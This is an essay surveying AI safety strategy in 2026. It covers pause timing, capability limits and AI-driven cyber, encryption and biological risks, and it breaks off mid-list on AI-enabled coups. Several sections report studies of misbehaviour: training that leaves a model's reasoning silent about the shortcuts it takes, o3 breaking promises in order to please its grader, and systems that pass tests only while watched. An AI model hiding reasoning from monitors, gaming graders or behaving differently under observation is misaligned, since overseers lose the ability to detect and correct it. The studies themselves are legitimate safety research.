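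Alignment has no equivalent of the proof checker, because nobody knows how to state "this system will not turn on us" as a precise claim about the billions of numbers in a neural network. An AI could prove a theorem about idealised agents, and a computer could confirm the proof, but someone would still have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether the theorem's assumptions describe the real system.

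AI's success in mathematics shows that it can carry out long, original research when the feedback is exact. That makes it more plausible that AI will do well on the measurable parts of alignment. But capability research has more of this kind of feedback, so it may advance faster. Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may appear only when AI works independently for days, so each experiment will take longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

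### When training changes what people can see

Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Training can spoil this evidence, as Google discovered by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly included the model's written reasoning when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts.

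*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the signs in its solutions are a fair measure, it would have taken 126 at the end and mentioned about 80, so the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the mentions would have recorded a drop of about a tenth, even though the total had grown by about a quarter.

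In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The model didn't need any intention to hide, because training favoured reasoning that left the shortcuts out. This is strong evidence that a safety measure can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. It is much weaker evidence about stronger systems, because the run was small, it wasn't part of any production model, and developers can avoid this particular mistake. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

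Other causes may be harder to avoid. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports on OpenAI's study of two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing down any reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning can improve. These are imperfect indicators, but they suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, similarly report from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had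 anticipated.

Training can also change why a model behaves well. As in the coin experiment, two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Here the goals are to do what the developers want and to do what the automated grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these goals apart.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish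 the job only by using it. These are the shares of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A developer who rewarded honesty would see only the right-hand column, where the rate of broken promises fell from 24 per cent to 9, so training would appear to have made the model more trustworthy. The invented documents may themselves have made the models somewhat more honest, so the gap between the columns is more informative than any single rate.

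The pattern also appeared in a task with an incentive to falsify reports, and in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In the style tests, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while the influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed little relative to one another. The growth was clear in some coding tests and weak or uncertain in others.

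Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. It comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. o3 is also an old model now, and the version OpenAI released had been through safety training. The experiment compares more training with less, so it provides no direct evidence about larger or more capable models. Wanting the grader's approval is also not the same as scheming for power. But the researchers expect the tendency to grow, because companies keep increasing reinforcement learning and pleasing the grader works in almost any task. They cite signs of it in newer systems. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signals that Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about being graded, although neither the task nor the model mentioned grading.

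If a superintelligence behaved well only to please its grader, nobody could predict what it would do once no grader could judge its work. The method that exposed the problem in o3 may also stop working by then, because a more capable model might realise that somebody had planted its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have acted.

### Predicting the next generation's faults

Researchers could settle much of this argument by testing predictions. Before developers train their next model, researchers would write down which faults they expect it to have, how common each will be, and which of today's remedies will still work. They would give the list to someone outside the company. After training, a separate team that hadn't seen the list would look for faults, and everyone could compare the findings with the predictions.

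Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to make such forecasts. It would predict the faults of generation N+1 using only what people knew at generation N, including how the developers planned to train the new model. It could practice on past models, since their successors' faults are already on record. This is a harder test than OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations, which can predict faults only once the new model exists.

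A good scoring rule rewards confidence only when it is justified. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the average squared difference between the probability somebody gave and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose researchers list ten possible faults and three of them appear:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for the three that appear, 10% for the others | 0.02 |
| 30% for every fault | 0.21 |
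| 5% for every fault | 0.27 |

The last forecaster was right to doubt seven of the ten faults but still does worst because of misplaced confidence about the other three, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake in a safety assessment.

The score should also count serious faults that nobody listed. Wen and colleagues would have done badly on this measure, since they foresaw none of their agents' tricks. And the forecasters should have to beat the simple forecast that the next model will have the same faults as the present one, at the same rates. If they can't, their research has not taught them much about what changes from one generation to the next.

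Better theory would help forecasters predict from causes instead of extending past trends. They could use the method introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The o3 result suggests a prediction they could register today, that further reinforcement learning in a different family of models will make honesty depend more on what the grader rewards.

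A good record would not prove that the last step was safe. A method that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of working for ten generations in a row. A long run of successes would also be consistent with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the lessons to fail only when an AI becomes able to take over. Bad forecasts would be stronger evidence. If researchers keep failing to predict the faults of a slightly stronger model that they can still study and switch off, they have no good reason to believe a low estimate of s.

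Forecasters could also try to predict two or three generations ahead. If their accuracy fell quickly with distance, developers would learn roughly how large a step they could take before their lessons stopped applying. They could then compare that with the step they planned to take to superintelligence.

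## How long a stage can last

In practice, people may have little choice about how long to stay at a stage, although the calculations so far assume that they can choose. If nobody stops there, the stage ends as soon as somebody works out how to build superintelligence, and AI that helps with research makes that happen sooner. If only some developers stop, the stage ends when one of the others overtakes them.

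### How much AI speeds up AI research

In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times faster at the start of the year and soon 1.6 times faster. This is one observer's judgement and is probably out of date, since by August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development.

Faster engineering speeds up research by a smaller factor. Suppose engineering takes half of a project's time, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Making engineering 1.6 times faster would then make the whole project only 1.23 times faster. Even instant engineering would only double the project's speed.

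A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The first two figures are consistent if coding was about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and the rest got no faster. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent.

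AI research may have different bottlenecks. Agents now do much more than write code, so they may take over some of the work that held the programmers up, such as testing. But they can't make a long training run finish early, and they still need chips for their experiments.

Another approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. In April, the research group Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by models that reason step by step before answering.

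More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

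This doesn't mean that AI has made research seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of its progress came from later stages of training. So part of the recent change may have come from OpenAI returning to work it had neglected. More computing power would also lower the loss without faster research. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement error, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

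None of these figures isolates how much AI speeds up AI research. The direct estimate is modest, and the acceleration in the models has several possible causes. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. A plan that needs the automated-researcher stage to last several years can't assume that it will.

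### When faster research lowers risk

A shorter stage isn't necessarily a more dangerous one, because faster research can also make people safer sooner. Suppose superintelligence is two years of capability research away at normal speed. The risk of the last step starts at 30 per cent, safety research at normal speed cuts it at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and the hazard is 2 per cent a year. If everybody takes the last step as soon as they can, the results are:

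| Capability research | Safety research | Length of stage | Risk of last step | Total risk, apart from entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 2 years | 11% | 14.5% |
| 4 times faster | 4 times faster | 6 months | 11% | 12% |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 6 months | 18% | 19% |
| 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 1 year | 4% | 6% |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, researchers do the same amount of safety work before the last step, and everyone spends less time exposed to the hazard. If safety research speeds up less, researchers do less safety work before the last step.

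In this example, if capability research went 4 times faster, safety research would need to go only 3.1 times faster to offset it, because the shorter stage is itself safer. But the calculation leaves out work that depends on calendar time, such as negotiating a treaty or finding out whether a safeguard holds up for a year. It is therefore sensible to require safety work to speed up at least as much as capability work.

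It isn't clear whether a shortage would hold back capability research or safety research more. A shortage of chips should hold back capability research more, but a shortage of good human judgement should hold back safety research more.

### Bostrom's short, late pause

People could also lengthen the stage by pausing. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence has the most detailed model of when to pause and for how long. In this model, Phase 1 lasts until somebody can deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

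The model has the risk fall by only 5 or 10 per cent a year in Phase 1. The "safety windfall" from studying the real system then comes at the start of Phase 2:

| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

The model converts each yearly fall, g, into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). It multiplies each rate by the years spent at it and adds up the results to get R. If the risk of launching today is p0, the risk at launch is

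p = p0 · exp(−R)

For the first 3.6 months, or 0.3 years, r is 1.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.36, and exp(−0.36) is 0.70, so 70 per cent of the risk remains.

Against this gain, Bostrom sets the deaths of people who would have lived if superintelligence had come sooner. The model starts from an average of 40 years of life remaining, which means a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. A successful launch extends that to 1,400 years and makes each year twice as good. The model also discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and includes some aversion to gambling with one's life. These are the best pauses if later safety progress takes the slower, 5 per cent rate:

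| Risk if launched today | Best pause if AGI is possible now | Best pause if AGI is five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5 years |

Most of the pauses end after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly when the assumed safety progress slows. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier rule for leaving a stage, since people should stay while the fall in risk is worth the wait. But nobody has measured when safety progress on a real AGI would slow, so the exact lengths mean little. The more useful result is that the first months after AGI becomes possible could be worth far more than the same number earlier or later.

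Bostrom sometimes recommends hurrying to the stage and then pausing there ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because the pause at first reduces risk much faster than Phase 1 does. A year of Phase 1 removes 5 per cent of the risk, while the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 per cent. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and people can go through Phase 1 as fast as they like. The best plan in the model is then to skip all five years and pause for 1.3 years.

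The risk at launch is about 20 per cent if people take the full five years and then pause for 1.3 years, and about 26 per cent if they skip the five years. Bostrom accepts the extra six percentage points because superintelligence would arrive five years sooner and save many of the people who would have died in the meantime. If only total risk matters, arriving sooner helps only by avoiding other catastrophes. Skipping the five years would then be worthwhile only if those catastrophes had a rate above about 1.5 per cent a year, fifteen times the background risk in Binder's example.

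The plan also relies on people stopping when they arrive. If they hurry and then can't pause, they launch at a 50 per cent risk, compared with about 39 per cent if they had gone at the ordinary pace and couldn't pause. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 very much, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine it. People may have more choice about the pause.

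### Letting tests decide

Another version of the model lets people run safety tests during the pause. They start with no idea whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so one result reveals little, but repeated failures strongly suggest that the risk is high. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after a run of failures.

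Tests can make the average pause longer or shorter. If AGI is possible now and later progress is slow, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. If later progress is faster, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. In both cases the people in the model are better off than if they had fixed the length of the pause in advance. This assumes that test results reflect how the system will behave after launch. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well only while it was being watched would be launched early.

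### Whose interests set the length

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. In the simplest version of his model, if waiting would never lower the risk, it is best to launch immediately even when the risk is 95 per cent, because a small chance of living another 1,400 years is worth more than the certainty of another 40.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to make people care about them. He adds that it measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want, and that most people would be appalled by the gambles it recommends. The paper also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks it reasonable to require a solid majority to agree before anybody builds superintelligence, but he would not require everyone on Earth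 to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

Bostrom says that the paper recommends no particular policy and leaves other moral views for later work. Häggström sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He worried in particular about how the conclusions might affect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who went on to call for a slowdown in September.

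Bostrom's defence, in his replies to readers, is that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complete moral view, and that governments already spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. By the same reasoning, the reader added, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

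The moral disagreement can greatly change how long the pause should be. Suppose AGI is possible now, with a 50 per cent risk and slow later progress. Under the earlier rule for minimising total risk, which ignores ordinary deaths, the best pause is 1.3 years if the hazard of catastrophe while waiting is 2 per cent a year, the same as Bostrom's. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the best pause is nearly 80 years. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore agree with Bostrom on a short pause if the stage itself is dangerous, but not if it is safe.

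Häggström's objection is a good reason not to use Bostrom's figures as a guide to total risk. It doesn't affect the idea that safety research would go fastest just after AGI became possible, which could be true no matter whose interests count.

### How pauses go wrong

All of these figures assume a pause that works as intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which one could backfire, including:

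- **It comes too early.** People decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped.
- **Work moves elsewhere.** Less careful developers, secret projects or the military carry on, with less oversight.
- **The rules miss the danger.** Companies spend their time on paperwork that does little to reduce the risk.
- **An agreement causes conflict.** Some countries cheat, or accuse others of cheating.
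- **Enforcement becomes oppressive.** A government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere uses that power for other purposes.
- **It ends badly.** Unused chips and methods cause a sudden jump in capability.
- **It never ends.** A short moratorium gradually becomes a permanent ban.

Even a call for a pause can do harm. If nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning.

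A pause could go on indefinitely without anyone choosing that. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By then, others with the same reasons to wait have replaced them. Competition would normally prevent this, so it is mainly a danger when one country or an international body controls the decision.

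Some of these failures are worse for total risk than others. A permanent ban that held would give up the benefits of superintelligence but avoid the last step. Driving the work into secret military projects is much worse, because somebody would still take the last step, probably with less preparation. Bostrom lists the failures without saying how likely any of them are, so his list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than to avoid one.

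### How much time a lead provides

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no regulator or treaty. It ends when a competitor catches up, so it can't become permanent, but it also can't last long.

The leader is only months ahead of developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. Its October report *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

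Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The trend is also uncertain. On one index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the gap was widest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and had narrowed to about two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap was narrowest in January 2025.

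These comparisons all use publicly available models. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a follower would need longer to match the leader's best model. That may partly explain why the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. But a leading company's nearest rival is usually another leading company. In early 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months.

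A few months could still be valuable if safety progress starts as quickly as Bostrom assumes. Three months would remove about 26 per cent of the risk, more than half of what 1.3 years would remove. If researchers instead cut the risk at a steady 50 per cent a year, three months would remove only about 12 per cent.

A short lead also weakens the case for hurrying. Suppose again that AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50 per cent risk, but rivals allow a pause of only three months. Developers who hurry would launch at a 37 per cent risk, compared with 29 per cent for those who go at the ordinary pace. The difference is eight percentage points instead of six.

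A lead limits how long a pause can last only if the followers keep going. If a company that is three months ahead stops by itself and its rival continues at the same speed, the rival catches up after three months. If both stop, the rival is still three months behind a year later. The pause can then last until an outsider catches up or one of the two cheats.

The length of a coordinated pause depends on who is outside it. An agreement among American companies would last until Chinese companies caught up. If Chinese companies joined, the main threats would be secret projects and countries that hadn't signed. For a close race, Bostrom suggests a limited pause in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Existing open-weight models would remain in circulation, so the agreement would also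 have to stop people from using large numbers of chips to train them further.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

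According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without being forced to. But both pauses were much shorter than the leads above, and a two-week pause would remove less than 5 per cent of the risk even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's model. A pause that short gives a company time to repair a known security fault but hardly any time to work on alignment.

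In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would make companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the proposal, governments could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Such a wait would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up the development of its successor. If safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 50 per cent a year, one wait removes about 8 to 12 per cent of the risk, and four in a row remove 28 to 39 per cent. But a company could meanwhile keep doing capability research with its older models, so the wait would only slow that research.

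Because the wait would be law, a company that obeyed it wouldn't fall behind its American rivals. But ninety days is about the length of Raschka's gap between open and closed models, so several waits in a row might let foreign developers catch up, unless they accepted similar rules or slowed down because they lacked American models to copy. A fixed wait is also too long for a model that is clearly safe and too short for one that keeps failing its tests, a weakness that Bostrom's testing model illustrates.

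Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits instead of waiting periods. In an essay of 30 November, covered by The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

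Under a limit of this kind, the pause would last until the safeguards were ready, even if that took five years. If every serious competitor kept to the limit, it could provide a much longer stage than anything OpenAI has done so far.

### Choosing a yardstick

In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." Companies can't agree on a limit without a way to measure how close they are to it. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is on average as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

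OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Companies would have to set a limit on this loss soon for the stage to last long. At the current pace, they would reach a limit 0.02 below the loss of today's best model in less than seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

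Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that a limit on loss alone has three faults. The first is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capability:

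| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and would have been the first to reach a limit, but o1 and o3 are more capable. A limit just below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their loss by altering how they train a model or how they format the test. Because each company uses its own code, outsiders can compare how quickly the losses fall but not the losses themselves. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This worry is serious because there is evidence that more reinforcement learning made o3's honesty depend more on what the grader wanted.

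In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models whose perplexity stayed the same still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit that stopped pretraining from improving would stretch twelve months of progress to about 23 months, or somewhere between 16 and 34. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, and companies under such a limit would presumably put more effort into everything else.

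Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not confident that the extra time would be enough. They think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those could then probably build still more capable AI despite the limit. Companies would also accumulate an overhang of better pretraining methods, which thieves might steal.

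They still support the limit because it would slow development down, and because improving an imperfect standard is easier than starting without one. They think comparing companies is less of a problem, since a third party could fairly easily write one test for all of them. An auditor would also have to look for cheating. In their most obvious example, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite but leaves it as capable as before.

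Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would be harder to reduce to one number, but two of them bear directly on how long a stage lasts and how dangerous it is. Kaplan also wants evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's two essays don't provide for any outside check, according to The Rupture Brief. Outside checks matter a lot for a coordinated pause, because a company has little reason to wait if it can't tell whether its rivals are waiting too.

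## Dangers and powers while a stage lasts

The abilities that make a stage useful can raise or lower h, the yearly hazard during that stage, because an AI that finds a security flaw can help people fix it or exploit it.

Only irreversible catastrophe counts towards h. Each kind of dangerous event therefore contributes its yearly rate, f, multiplied by q, the chance that humanity never recovers from it:

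h = f1·q1 + f2·q2 + …

A stage can be full of serious trouble and still have a low h, if people can recover from nearly all of it.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers the most evidence about how AI changes f, and in 2026 both attackers and defenders gained.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on August 31. One person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use, four days after two of its flaws became public. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so keeping the best American models away from criminals would not have prevented the attack. The agents also ignored an instruction to leave 28 countries alone,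 so even the attacker didn't fully control them.

A security patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI tool built to work backwards from patches to attacks. The defenders' problem is mostly timing. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to turn a patch into an attack, and a typical organisation took 30 days to install it. The organisation was protected a month before an attack was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the defenders' to ten, both are much faster, but the organisation is exposed for a week.

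Hurrying can also do harm. In November, the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described organisations racing to patch flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages. The US director of national intelligence blamed the PHP patches for an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), where some systems did not restart as expected. Other outages that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the air traffic system. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that cyberattacks had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its own. Only the NSA outage is therefore good evidence of the harm AI-driven patching can do.

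Defenders may still gain the advantage in the long run. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for good. Carlsmith suggests that AI could prove large amounts of code secure, which would make it much harder for a rogue AI to escape or steal computing power. But AI also writes much new code, with new flaws, and old equipment may never be repaired. A short stage might therefore include the wave of attacks but end before the better defences are in place.

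Developers can also try to make a model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing its weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81, so it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored only 33, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering took away. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, and nobody has shown how much that would cost. Filtering may deter casual criminals, but open models trail the best closed ones in this field by only six or seven months, so it can't keep strong hacking tools out of circulation for long.

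None of this evidence measures the net effect on security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. To know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, one would also need to count the attacks that AI-assisted repairs prevented, which leave no record.

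### Weaknesses in encryption

RSA, a common form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic split an 896-bit number with Claude's help (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

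This was an engineering achievement that used no new mathematics. Current RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits, and by the standard formula for the best public method, factoring a number of that size takes about 35 billion times as much work as this did. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, takes only about 30 times as much. AI has therefore made old, weak RSA keys easier to break without threatening the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

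A discovery announced in December may be more serious. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies will move their systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the NSA and two other US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that nobody has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws break them or only weaken the theory behind them.

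The case partly favours defenders, because the people who found the weaknesses told the government first and a replacement already exists. But replacing encryption protects only future messages. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to unlock later. Some equipment also has its encryption permanently built in, so its owners would have to replace the whole device.

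Anthropic's models found a new attack on the mathematics of two of the replacement standards, which rely on structures called lattices. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the computation required "galactic", far more than older attacks need, and those are already impractical. The new attack would also require a large quantum computer. The reviewers expect it to improve but don't know whether it will ever threaten the standards in use. The same research made them more confident in a less efficient type of lattice encryption. They recommend combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all.

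### Biological misuse

Biological defences take much longer to install than software patches. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, which a leading model could already do by 2025. The median fell back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

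These are opinions about an event with almost no track record. A trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested one link in the chain by giving 153 novices laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

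That is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is little evidence about trained biologists or today's much stronger models. A small increase in the number of capable attackers could also matter a lot if one success is enough. Defence could improve too, and Carlsmith lists cheap, rapid tests, better disease surveillance, faster vaccine development and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. But people have to manufacture and deploy these, while a model's advice is available the day the model is released. Screening DNA orders is attractive because it would work even against people who had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

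### Who holds the advantage

The ability to break into other people's systems is also a form of power. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that those who know about the encryption weaknesses are apparently sworn to secrecy, while everyone else has to work from "breadcrumbs". The secrecy is defensible, since publishing the details could help attackers, but it also means that two companies and a government know something important about everyone's security that no outsider can check.

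Besides pausing for safety work, a developer with a large lead could help enforce an agreement. Carlsmith mentions monitoring devices on chips, inspections that protect privacy, hacking techniques for shutting down dangerous projects and, in the extreme case, AI in the armed forces. But a group that can shut down a rival's data centre to enforce a treaty can also do it just to eliminate competition. Whether this power makes the stage safer depends on who can authorise its use and who can stop it.

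In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
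- The head of an AI project secretly trains loyalty into systems that others then use, perhaps in the army.
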